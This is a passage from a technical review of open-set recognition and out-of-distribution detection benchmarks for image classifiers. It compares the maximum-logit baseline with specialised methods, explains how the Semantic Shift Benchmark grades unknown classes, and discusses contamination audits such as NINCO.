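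The baseline's improvement also shows up in independent work. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) used the cosine schedule on SVHN, with a different network and without label smoothing or ensembling. It reports 94.0% with MSP and 94.3% with MLS, far above the copied 88.6% but below the 97.1% that Vaze and colleagues obtained with MLS. Label smoothing and ensembling can't explain the remaining gap, because Vaze and colleagues used neither to reach 97.1%, but differences in the network, the augmentation or the number of epochs might.

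### Out-of-distribution benchmarks

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, Vaze and colleagues applied MLS to strong networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They averaged the AUROC over six other image datasets, including textures, indoor scenes and house numbers.

| Method (average AUROC, %) | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.9 | 75.5 |
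| ODIN | 91.1 | 77.4 |
| Energy score | 91.9 | 79.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.3 | 84.1 |
| VOS | 94.1 | not given |
| MLS on a strong network | 95.1 | 80.8 |

On CIFAR-10, MLS beat VOS, which trains with synthetic outliers, by one point. On CIFAR-100, MLS trailed the Mahalanobis method by 3.3 points. That method measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features spread.

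This comparison favours MLS because the other figures come from earlier papers that used other networks. The energy score is a smoothed maximum logit, so it should perform almost like MLS on the same network, but here MLS leads it by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues later ran both on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers over a similar set of collections and found 94.5% for energy and 94.4% for MLS. Most of the 3.2 points therefore probably comes from the stronger network. This is consistent with the main argument of Vaze and colleagues, but it means the table doesn't show which scoring rule is better.

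MLS and ARPL+CS networks of the same architecture were trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, MLS reached 77.7% and ARPL+CS 73.0%. Using a stronger network from other researchers raised MLS to 83.2%, still below the 85.6% that OpenHybrid's developers had reported.

### Did accuracy cause the improvement?

The results support the claim that a well-trained ordinary classifier rejected unknown classes about as well as the specialised methods of 2021. The results don't establish that higher accuracy caused the improvement, because every step of the training recipe changes more about a network than its accuracy.

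On TinyImageNet, the earlier improvements to the MLS baseline raised AUROC by about half a point per point of accuracy. Label smoothing then added 4.6 points of AUROC, compared with about 0.8 expected at that rate, so close to four points of the final 83.0% AUROC seem to come from an effect that accuracy doesn't measure.

The four points gained from label smoothing decide the comparison on TinyImageNet. Without it, the ordinary classifier scored 78.4%, level with the published result for ARPL+CS (78.2%) and below OpenHybrid's (79.3%). Vaze and colleagues also smoothed heavily, choosing a value of 0.9. Under the usual formula with 20 classes, this gives a training target of 14.5% for the correct class and 4.5% for each of the others. Later work with other networks and datasets has found that label smoothing can also harm rejection.

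Label smoothing played no part on the other five datasets, where its best value was zero. On CIFAR-10, longer training, a better schedule and augmentation alone raised the ordinary classifier's score with MSP from 67.7% to 90.1%. The general result holds without label smoothing, but TinyImageNet's near-straight line is weaker evidence that accuracy drives rejection than it appears.

Small reversals support the same conclusion. CutOut lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised AUROC by 0.6. The new recipe also lowered ARPL+CS's score on MNIST from 99.7% to 99.2%, and OSRCI's score on SVHN from 91.0% to 89.9%.

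### Small datasets, where some of the lead returns

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network, ResNet18, and used the techniques of Vaze and colleagues to get the highest accuracy they could. With both methods scored by MLS, ARPL+CS had an average AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 90.3% for the baseline.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ARPL+CS | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, ARPL+CS |
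|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR+10 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR+50 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 91.8 | 94.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 83.4 | 86.9 | 81.3 | 84.8 |

On TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS was also 3.5 points more accurate, so accuracy may explain part of its lead. Accuracy can't explain its 2.9-point lead on CIFAR+50, where the accuracies are practically the same, so specialised training seems to have helped there.

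But the ordinary classifier in this experiment was weak by 2021 standards. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 200 epochs, while Vaze and colleagues had reached 96.5% on CIFAR+50 with a smaller network trained for 600. With the longer recipe, ARPL+CS led the ordinary classifier by only 0.2 points there. As on TinyImageNet, its advantage shrinks as the ordinary classifier improves.

Scoring rules developed on weaker classifiers fared worse. ReAct, which trims unusually large activations inside the network before scoring, left the average for MLS almost unchanged on the ordinary classifiers (90.0% with ReAct, 90.3% without). ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer, lowered the average to 85.1%. SHE, which compares an image's features with those of training images from each class, averaged 77.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ReAct has little to improve when the classifier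 is strong enough.

*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports a similar baseline result in video, where a system learns an action from one or a few example clips. A plain softmax classifier was competitive at rejecting unknown actions, and MLS consistently beat MSP on the dataset where the study compared them. Accuracy and rejection also rose together, but that comparison pools five datasets, so the trend partly reflects differences in their difficulty.

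### Large-scale re-evaluations

The ordinary classifier compares better with the specialised methods at ImageNet scale. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that it had an average AUROC of 84.1%, compared with 82.1% for ARPL+CS, when both were scored with MLS.

Wang and colleagues also tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when shown images from an extra set of outliers. On the small benchmarks it scored 93.6% with MLS, 3.3 points above the ordinary classifier. On the large one it did worse than the ordinary classifier, scoring 80.8% with scene photographs as the extra images and 71.1% with a broad collection of web photographs. They attribute the small-scale success to overlap between the extra images and the test images. At scale, it is hard to find extra images that cover every kind of unknown.

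Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct comparison, reported in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 120 epochs with identical optimiser settings, using three methods: ordinary training, training with an added "garbage" output for images of extra classes (called negative classes), and entropic open-set (EOS) loss, which trains the network towards equal probabilities on the negative images, much as Outlier Exposure does. They combined each network with five scoring methods on three divisions of ImageNet.

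| Known classes | Unknown classes | Ordinary training, MSP | Ordinary training, MLS | Best of 15 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Devices, vehicles, food | 88.1 | 96.9 | 97.9 (EOS, MLS) |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 77.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 (ordinary, MLS) |
| Mixed categories | Similar classes from those categories | 80.1 | 83.6 | 84.9 (garbage output, MLS) |

Ordinary training with MLS always had the highest AUROC of any combination or came within 1.3 points of it. This strongly supports the 2021 result, because the rival methods had the advantage of real negative images for training or tuning, which the ordinary network lacked.

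Training on negative images with EOS mainly helped the model reject the classes those images came from. On new photographs of these classes, EOS raised the AUROC of MLS from 86.0% to 99.6% when the known classes were dog breeds, and from 72.0% to 91.5% in the mixed division. On classes absent from training, it raised AUROC by one point for the dog breeds, lowered it by 2.3 points for the hunting dogs and made almost no difference in the mixed division. Operators who know which irrelevant objects their system will meet should certainly train it on them, but rejecting unknown classes is a different problem.

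The ranking of the methods also changes at strict thresholds. With the threshold set to accept one unknown image in a thousand, MLS on the ordinary dog-breed network accepted and correctly labelled 14% of the known images. OpenMax with the same training reached 28%, although its AUROC was lower, at 92.0% against 96.9% for MLS. In the mixed division, with one unknown image in ten accepted, plain MSP did slightly better than MLS, at 54% against 52%. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that AUROC is misleading here, and that none of the methods improves much on MSP when known and unknown classes are similar.

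In a successor study, van den Bergh and colleagues found a way to make the extra training images help on large datasets. They trained every network from scratch, so that none had seen the unknown classes in pretraining, and tested five training methods with each of five scoring rules. Methods that reduce the feature norm of the extra images did very well on small datasets but could fall below the baseline on ImageNet. When an extra class looked like a known one, training also reduced the known class's feature norm, and no scoring rule could recover the lost information. A classifier with one additional output for the extra images avoided this problem and, with a scoring rule that uses the feature norm, gave the best results on both the small datasets and ImageNet.

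The ranking of the two main approaches reversed between the studies. Bisgin and colleagues had found the additional output worse than EOS throughout, but they used a different optimiser and weighted the training classes so that the many negative images would not dominate. Either choice might explain the reversal, and neither concerns the idea the methods are meant to test.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

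The ordinary classifier and its rival need the same scoring rule. van den Bergh and colleagues propose splitting any gain into the part due to training and the part due to scoring. Applied to the small-benchmark averages of Wang and colleagues, a paper that compared ARPL+CS using MLS with an ordinary classifier using MSP would report a gain of 3.4 points:

$$92.3 - 88.9 = \underbrace{(92.3 - 90.3)}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{(90.3 - 88.9)}_{\text{scoring}} = 2.0 + 1.4$$

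Only 2.0 points belong to the special training. The other 1.4 are available to anyone who swaps the score on an ordinary network.

A fair comparison also requires the same network and pretraining. RPL, the predecessor of ARPL, had published results of 70.2% on TinyImageNet with the usual small network and 80.9% with a larger one, a larger gain than most new methods claim. Sun and Dong describe a similar result by Azizmalayeri and Rohban, who found that a vision transformer with plain softmax scores could outperform other open-set methods.

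Training every method under the same conditions is not enough for a fair comparison if the ordinary classifier ends up weak. Bahavan and colleagues (2026) trained every method on the same backbone for 200 epochs, and the specialised methods ConOSR and SpHOR beat ordinary training on every bird, aircraft and car test. On the easier unknown birds, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 73.2% and SpHOR 80.8%, both with MSP. Vaze and colleagues had reported 88.3% on that test in 2021 with an ordinary classifier and MLS. Every AUROC in Bahavan and colleagues' main results, including those of their own method, is below the 2021 baseline for the same test. The 2021 networks had different pretraining and were trained for three times as many epochs, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. Still, the specialised methods' lead in 2026 is over a classifier much weaker than one available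 five years earlier. In their main tables, Bahavan and colleagues also score ordinary training with MSP alone and omit its accuracy.

Training every method with identical settings can also make a comparison unfair. On TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS worked better with a smaller batch and a lower learning rate than those used for the ordinary classifier, and retrained OSRCI needed learning rates ten times lower. Vaze and colleagues therefore tuned each method separately. Methods should receive equal tuning effort, total training and access to extra images, and tuning must use only classes that a real system would have.

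Accuracy is harder to deal with because some methods raise it themselves. *Informed Mixing* (2025) presents an augmentation method and reports accuracy almost two points higher than its competitors on half of TinyImageNet. That gain is useful in deployment whatever its source, but testing whether the method improves rejection beyond what accuracy brings requires an ordinary classifier trained to the same accuracy, or at least accuracy and rejection scores reported side by side. *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning* (2025) follows the better practice of reporting MLS for both ordinary and contrastive training and listing accuracy next to AUROC and OSCR.

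## How does the Semantic Shift Benchmark decide what counts as a new class?

Every comparison so far assumes it is clear which test images show a new class, but on the small benchmarks it often isn't. Vaze and colleagues explain why with an example about pets. Suppose a classifier trains on two classes, one containing only photographs of labradors and the other only photographs of British shorthair cats, and then receives a poodle and a sphynx cat. If the classes stand for breeds, both animals are new and the classifier should reject them. If they stand for dogs and cats, neither animal is new and rejecting either is a mistake. The training images are the same in both cases, and class names don't help because an ordinary classifier trains only on class numbers.

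A class is new only relative to some system of classes. According to Vaze and colleagues, such a system fixes which features change the label, which they call "axes of variation", and which can vary without changing it, such as pose, lighting or an animal's sex. Two classes, such as labradors and shorthairs, give almost no information about these axes. Size, muzzle shape, coat and even the usual background might each separate the two breeds, so a network could rely on any of them and still label the training images correctly. Whether a poodle counts as a new class depends on which feature is used, so the problem is ill-posed.

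Scheirer and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition (OSR), assumed "no nested classes", meaning that an image can't be both an example of a class and a counterexample to it. The classes "Labrador" and "dog" break this assumption because every Labrador is a dog, so whoever builds a benchmark first has to decide how specific the classes should be.

### What the small benchmarks leave open

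CIFAR+10 chooses its new classes badly. Its known classes are airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, and *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) describes the usual unknowns as ten animal classes drawn at random from CIFAR-100. The four vehicles are so different that they don't show how broad a class is meant to be, so it is unclear whether a van, for instance, would count as a new class or as a kind of truck. The animals are certainly new classes, but they also differ from the vehicles in colour, texture and background. Vaze and colleagues point out that a high score could come from any of these differences.

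They also found a sign that noticing new classes and noticing odd-looking images are separate problems. With the maximum logit score (MLS), their ordinary CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 83.3% on house numbers, but only 73.5% on random noise, which looks least like the training data. The published results for Outlier Exposure showed the opposite pattern, with 95.7% on noise and 75.7% on CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues suggest that the two problems may have different solutions. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends the complaint to most benchmarks for detecting new classes.

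The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) contains three fine-grained datasets, in which every class is a variety of one thing (birds, cars or aircraft), and a large test on ImageNet. In the bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), all 200 classes are species. A network that learns 100 of them gets many examples of what separates one species from another and of what doesn't, such as a bird's age, sex and pose. A 101st species is then new by the same rule that separates the first 100. Vaze and colleagues say they chose the fine-grained datasets because they define a class clearly, not because they are hard.

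Some unknown classes are still much easier to reject than others, so the benchmark also grades them by difficulty. In all four datasets, the grades come from labels or names that people gave the classes. They don't depend on any classifier's scores, unlike the levels used by Galil and colleagues, which are specific to each network.

### Birds: similarity to the nearest known species

Each CUB photograph carries labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaged over a species, these labels give a list of 312 numbers between 0 and 1, which record how often each attribute appears in its photographs. Vaze and colleagues scale each list to length one and multiply two lists entry by entry to get the similarity of two species. An unknown species $u$ gets the similarity of its closest match among the known species $C$:

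$$s(u) = \max_{c \in C} \; \frac{m_u \cdot m_c}{\lVert m_u \rVert \, \lVert m_c \rVert}$$

Here $m_u$ and $m_c$ are the attribute lists. An invented example with three attributes, two known species (A and B) and two unknown species (C and D) illustrates the rule.

| Species | Hooked bill | Yellow breast | Grey legs | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (known) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | |
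| B (known) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| C (unknown) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| D (unknown) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For C and A, the products add up to 0.64 + 0 + 0.36 = 1.00. The list for A has length 1 and the list for C has length 1.02, so the similarity is 1.00 / 1.02 = 0.98. C is almost identical to A, and this similarity is its grade. D is fairly similar to both known species but not very close to either, so it gets a grade of 0.86 and counts as the easier of the two to reject.

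Vaze and colleagues ranked all the unknown species this way and divided the ranking into Easy, Medium and Hard groups of roughly equal size. They chose the known species by drawing a million random selections and keeping the one that left the hardest unknowns. CUB in the SSB therefore has a single, deliberately difficult split into known and unknown species, whereas the older benchmarks average over five random splits.

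### Cars and aircraft: grades from the class names

Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, has no attribute labels, so the grade comes from the class names, which list make, model, type and year, as in "Aston Martin V8 Vantage Convertible 2012". FGVC-Aircraft, a collection of aircraft photographs, arranges its classes in a tree, where each variant (such as the Airbus A330-200) belongs to a family (the A330) and each family to a manufacturer (Airbus).

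| Grade of the unknown class | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Same make as a known class, different model | Manufacturer has no known class |
| Medium | Same make and model, different type | Known manufacturer, different family |
| Hard | Same make, model and type, different year | Known family, different variant |

If the A330-200 is a known class, an unknown A330-300 is therefore Hard. An Airbus from a family with no known member is Medium.

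"Easy" means different things for aircraft and cars. An Easy aircraft shares nothing with the known classes in the label tree, while an Easy car still shares its make with one of them. Vaze and colleagues consider the aircraft tree a fair guide to appearance, since aircraft from different manufacturers differ more than variants from the same one. They call the car grades the most troublesome to define, because the hierarchy of names may not match how alike the cars look. They merged the Medium and Hard cars because the two groups turned out to be about equally similar to the known classes.

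### ImageNet: distance to all 1,000 known classes

The known classes in the large test are the standard 1,000 of ImageNet. The unknown ones come from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the full collection with about 11,000 object classes. Both sets of classes have places in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, so that "elephant" sits below "mammal", which sits below "animal". The distance between two classes is the number of steps along the tree from one to the other. Vaze and colleagues add up an unknown class's distances to all the known classes:

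$$D(u) = \sum_{c=1}^{1000} d(u, c)$$

They sort the unknown classes by this total and take 1,000 distant ones as Easy and 1,000 close ones as Hard.

The total can rank classes differently from the nearest-match rule used for birds. In the three-attribute example, C has the closer match, but D's similarities add up to 1.72 and C's to 1.57, so a sum would make D the harder class. With 1,000 known classes, a single close match has little effect on the total. An unknown class that is 2 steps from one known class and 14 steps from the other 999 has a total of 13,988. A class exactly 13 steps from every known class has a total of 13,000, so it ranks as closer even though no known class is near it. Yet one lookalike is enough to cause errors, since a classifier can mistake a viceroy butterfly for a monarch however far the viceroy is from unrelated classes such as fire engines.

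The sum also depends on how specific a class is. Moving one step down a branch brings a class nearer to the known classes inside that branch and takes it further from all the others. If the branch holds 10 of the 1,000 known classes, the step adds 990 to the sum and subtracts 10. The more specific class has the larger sum when the branch holds fewer than half of the known classes. Broad classes therefore tend to be rated as close to the known classes and narrow classes as distant, regardless of which known classes they resemble.

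Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, avoided both effects in a benchmark built from the same collection at about the same time. They wanted to measure how well a network's features carry over to new classes, not how well it rejects them. Their grade is the similarity to the single closest known class, using a measure that allows for how specific the classes are:

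$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{2 \log p(a \wedge b)}{\log p(a) + \log p(b)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all classes at or below a point in the tree, and $a \wedge b$ is the lowest shared ancestor of the two classes. In a tree of 10,000 classes, two classes with nothing below them have a similarity of 0.5 if their lowest shared ancestor covers 100 classes, and 0.25 if it covers 1,000.

Sariyildiz and colleagues also removed every class that lies above a known one in the hierarchy, such as "cat", because "tiger cat" is among the 1,000 known classes. Otherwise, a photograph of a tiger cat could be a correct example of both a known class and an unknown one. Vaze and colleagues describe no such step for their ImageNet sets, and their sum of distances would tend to rank broad classes like "cat" as close, so an audit of the benchmark could check for these overlaps. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues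 (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, later returned to the nearest-match rule, counting the steps in the tree of life to the closest known species.

The total is still informative. A class in a branch with many known classes has short paths to all of them, and in the examples Vaze and colleagues show, the Hard classes look much more like their closest known class than the Easy ones do.

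### The size of each test

The table gives the number of classes, with the number of test images in brackets.

| Dataset | Known | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 100 (2,884) | 32 (915) | 34 (1,004) | 34 (991) |
| Stanford Cars | 98 (3,948) | 76 (3,170) | merged with Hard | 22 (923) |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 (1,668) | 20 (667) | 17 (565) | 13 (433) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (50,000) | 1,000 (50,000) | none | 1,000 (50,000) |

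The fine-grained tests are small. The Hard aircraft group has 13 classes, so a network that confuses two or three of them with known variants can lose several points. For their main results, Vaze and colleagues combined Medium and Hard into a single "Hard" group, which has 68 bird classes and 30 aircraft classes.

### Pretraining without the unknown classes

A few thousand photographs are too few to train a large network well from scratch, so researchers usually start fine-grained classifiers from a network pretrained on ImageNet. That would spoil the test, because ImageNet has classes that overlap with the birds, cars and aircraft. A network might already have learned to recognise an "unknown" bird, just as the vision transformer in the earlier ImageNet comparison had been pretrained on its unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues instead started from a network pretrained on Places, a collection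 of scene photographs, using self-supervised training, which needs no labels. Some scenes presumably include a parked car or an aeroplane, but this training doesn't teach a network to tell one model from another.

They then trained a ResNet50 on each fine-grained dataset for 600 epochs, using images of 448 by 448 pixels and retuning the augmentation and label smoothing for each dataset. Each network took one to two days to train. For ImageNet they used a ready-made ResNet50 trained on the 1,000 known classes.

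They compared this ordinary classifier, scored with MLS, to ARPL+, the reciprocal-point method trained with the improved recipe. For ImageNet, they made the ARPL+ network by training the ready-made network for 10 more epochs with the ARPL objective. They left out the confusing samples because these needed too much computation. With them, a 12 GB graphics card could process only two images at a time, and a week of training on four larger cards gave results slightly below those of ARPL+.

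### The first results

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | AUROC, Easy | AUROC, Hard | OSCR, Easy | OSCR, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | MLS | 86.2 | 88.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 73.1 |
| CUB | ARPL+ | 85.9 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 69.6 |
| Stanford Cars | MLS | 97.1 | 94.0 | 82.2 | 92.2 | 81.1 |
| Stanford Cars | ARPL+ | 96.9 | 94.8 | 83.6 | 92.8 | 82.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | MLS | 91.7 | 90.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 | 79.8 |
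| FGVC-Aircraft | ARPL+ | 91.5 | 87.0 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| ImageNet | MLS | 78.8 | 78.7 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 63.4 |
| ImageNet | ARPL+ | 78.2 | 79.3 | 74.0 | 66.3 | 63.0 |

Vaze and colleagues conclude that the ordinary classifier performs comparably to ARPL+, the specialised method. The ordinary classifier's AUROC is 1.6 points higher on average across the eight comparisons. It leads by 3.7 to 4.8 points on birds and aircraft, but trails by 0.6 to 1.4 on cars and ImageNet.

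On CUB the two methods differ by 0.3 points in accuracy and 4.8 points in AUROC on the Easy species, so two classifiers can be almost equally accurate and still differ clearly in rejection. The special training seems to have done harm there. But each dataset has only one division into known and unknown classes, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap would remain with another division. The results also don't test the correlation between accuracy and rejection, because the two methods have nearly the same accuracy on every dataset.

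On ImageNet, ARPL+ has a higher AUROC than the ordinary classifier, but the ordinary classifier has a higher open-set classification rate (OSCR) because it labels slightly more of the known images correctly.

The main table merges Medium with Hard, but Vaze and colleagues also report average precision for the three grades separately. This is calculated by sorting all the images from the lowest "known" score to the highest, finding the share of unknown images so far each time an unknown image appears, and averaging those shares. Guessing gives an average precision of roughly the share of unknown images in the test. The last row for each dataset shows this share, estimated from the image counts.

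| Average precision (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, MLS | 67.1 | 58.2 | 47.2 |
| CUB, ARPL+ | 59.9 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| CUB, guessing | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| FGVC-Aircraft, MLS | 69.2 | 58.2 | 39.6 |
| FGVC-Aircraft, ARPL+ | 66.9 | 58.9 | 34.4 |
| FGVC-Aircraft, guessing | 29 | 25 | 21 |

Both methods get worse from Easy to Medium to Hard on both datasets, so the grades are at least in the intended order. For the birds, the share of unknown images hardly changes between grades, so MLS's 20-point fall must come from the species themselves. The fall for aircraft is steeper, partly because there are fewer Hard images. The ordinary classifier's lead on CUB also shrinks with difficulty, from 7.2 points on the Easy species to 1.9 on the Hard ones.

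### Similarity against the number of unknown classes

Before the SSB, papers described the difficulty of an open-set test by its "openness", which Scheirer and colleagues defined from the number of classes alone:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are the ones the system must identify, normally all the training classes, and the testing classes include known and unknown ones. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, noticed that the openness formula can give a negative value when the target classes are only some of the training classes. For example, openness is about −5% with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replaced the target classes in the formula with the training classes, which gives the same result when the system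 must identify all the training classes.

*Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning (2022)* states the assumption behind the measure, that a task is harder when it includes more unseen classes. The retrained ordinary classifier's results on the small benchmarks don't support this assumption.

| Benchmark | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC with MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
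| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 83.0% |

The classifier does better on CIFAR+50 than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR+50 is the most open of the four benchmarks and CIFAR-10 is the least open. In CIFAR+50, the known classes are vehicles and the unknown classes are animals, while in CIFAR-10, cats can be a known class and dogs an unknown one.

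Vaze and colleagues compared the effects of semantic similarity and openness on ImageNet. AUROC was 5.9 points lower on the Hard classes than on the Easy classes for MLS, and 5.3 points lower for ARPL+, although both sets have 1,000 unknown classes and so the same openness, 18%. When they instead drew unknown classes at random and increased their number from 1,000 to 10,000, openness rose from 18% to 59%, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. The effect of similarity was therefore roughly ten times as large. It was larger still on the fine-grained datasets, where AUROC for MLS fell by 8.4 to 11.8 points from Easy to Hard.

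The number of unknown classes has a tiny effect partly because of how AUROC is calculated. AUROC compares one known image with one unknown image at a time, so it should stay about the same if the extra unknown classes are drawn at random from the same pool. The 0.6-point effect may be little more than chance. The number of unknown classes can matter for other measures. Scheirer and colleagues preferred the F-measure, which falls as a system wrongly accepts more unknown images, and a test with more unknown classes usually has more unknown images.

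Openness also can't distinguish between the cases a user would care about. Scheirer and colleagues expected it to approach 100% for almost any unconstrained real-world problem. A classifier of 100 bird species that meets 10,000 other classes has an openness of 86%, whether those classes are other birds or furniture.

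## Do these tests measure new classes or some other difference between images?

A rejection test needs unknown images that contain no known class and otherwise look like the known images. Many test sets used with ImageNet classifiers don't meet both conditions. In some, supposedly unknown photographs show a known class, so the test counts an error when a classifier correctly accepts them. In others, the unknown photographs come from a different source, so a score can separate them by style without detecting the new class.

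### Known classes in the "unknown" images

The ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) draws its unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, as do several similar test sets. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked by hand whether 400 random images from each commonly used set were really unknown, ignoring the few unclear ones. They counted an image as unknown only if it showed no object from the 1,000 known classes, even in the background.

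| Test set | Source of the images | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist, a wildlife site | 57.0% |
| SSB, Easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB, Hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| Set of Galil and colleagues | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| Textures | Photographs of patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
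| OpenImage-O | Open Images, screened by people | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With 400 images per set, each figure is accurate to within about five points. Sometimes an unknown class overlaps with a known one. The SSB's unknown classes include the rainbow lorikeet, although "lorikeet" is a known class. Other images happen to include a known object, such as a plate in a photograph of a table knife. Galil and colleagues had removed overlapping classes such as "bear" from their set, but filtering by class name doesn't remove images with a known object in the background.

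Bitterwolf and colleagues think that sets based on ImageNet-21K are especially prone to this. Both ImageNet-21K and the standard 1,000 classes mix broad and narrow categories from the WordNet tree, so a class in one can contain a class in the other. Some overlaps don't appear in the tree. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any breed in WordNet, but its photographs mostly show German shepherds, a known class. An automatic filter good enough to find all such cases would already solve the problem that the test poses. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a clean and difficult set without checking the images by hand.

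Contamination penalises the classifiers that recognise the most objects. One test photograph shows a flying fox, an unknown animal, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which counted as a success. Contamination therefore probably weakens the measured link between accuracy and rejection. This may partly explain why Vaze and colleagues found a weaker correlation on the Easy set (0.63), which is more contaminated, than on the Hard set (0.88), but the audit alone can't confirm it.

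The audit also changes what a high AUROC means. Suppose a detector rejects every image without a known object and treats the contaminated images exactly like ordinary known ones. It would win every comparison with a clean image and half of those with a contaminated one, so its AUROC on the Hard set would be

$$0.584 \times 100 + 0.416 \times 50 = 79.2\%$$

On the Easy set it would be 73.3%. The ordinary ResNet50 that Vaze and colleagues tested scored 78.7% there, so it must have given low scores to many photographs that show a known class. A detector can exceed these levels only by missing known objects or giving them lower scores than usual.

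The overlap also occurs with classifiers that weren't trained on ImageNet. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier of 365 kinds of scene and took ImageNet as the source of unknown images. The classifier labeled an ImageNet photograph of the class "alp" as "mountain". The usual protocol counts that as an error because the photograph comes from another dataset, though most users would accept the answer. When Recalcati and colleagues instead sorted the ImageNet classes by how close in meaning they were to the scene classes, the ranking of the detectors changed.

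### NINCO, a set checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Just over half of the classes come from Species, and the rest mostly from collections of food, household objects and scenes. They compared each candidate class with dictionary definitions and biological taxonomy, and interpreted the known classes broadly. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because one known class is named "orangutan", even though the Latin name listed with it belongs only to the Bornean species. They then looked at every image, with a classifier's top five predictions beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 known classes, and deleted any image in which a known object was even partly visible.

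Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged the false acceptance rate over the 64 classes. This is the same measure as the false positive rate in the almond experiment, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. With the maximum softmax probability (MSP), false acceptance fell roughly linearly as the networks' accuracy rose, which agrees with Vaze and colleagues. But this trend disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues used the best detector for each network. The networks trained only on the 1,000 known classes then all performed about equally well, whatever their accuracy.

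Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K rejected unknown images better than their accuracy would suggest. BiT, a pretrained convolutional network with an accuracy of 82.3%, accepted 40.7% of the unknown images with its best detector. EfficientNetV2 without that pretraining was more accurate, at 85.1%, but accepted 54.4%. Familiarity with the unknown classes doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the gain was not substantially different on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K.

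Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that a network will later reject images of it. The best combination in the study, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and scored with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions. ImageNet-21K has a class for fur seals, and a transformer with all the ImageNet-21K outputs labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly. A network can therefore learn the visual difference, but the version fine-tuned on 1,000 classes no longer used it for rejection. That version also accepted 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels.

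### Unknown classes from the same source

NINCO excludes objects from the known classes, but its images come from collections other than ImageNet. Photographs from a wildlife site may differ from ImageNet's in framing, resolution or background, and a detector could use these differences. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) therefore returned to ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those of the known classes, and cleaned it more thoroughly.

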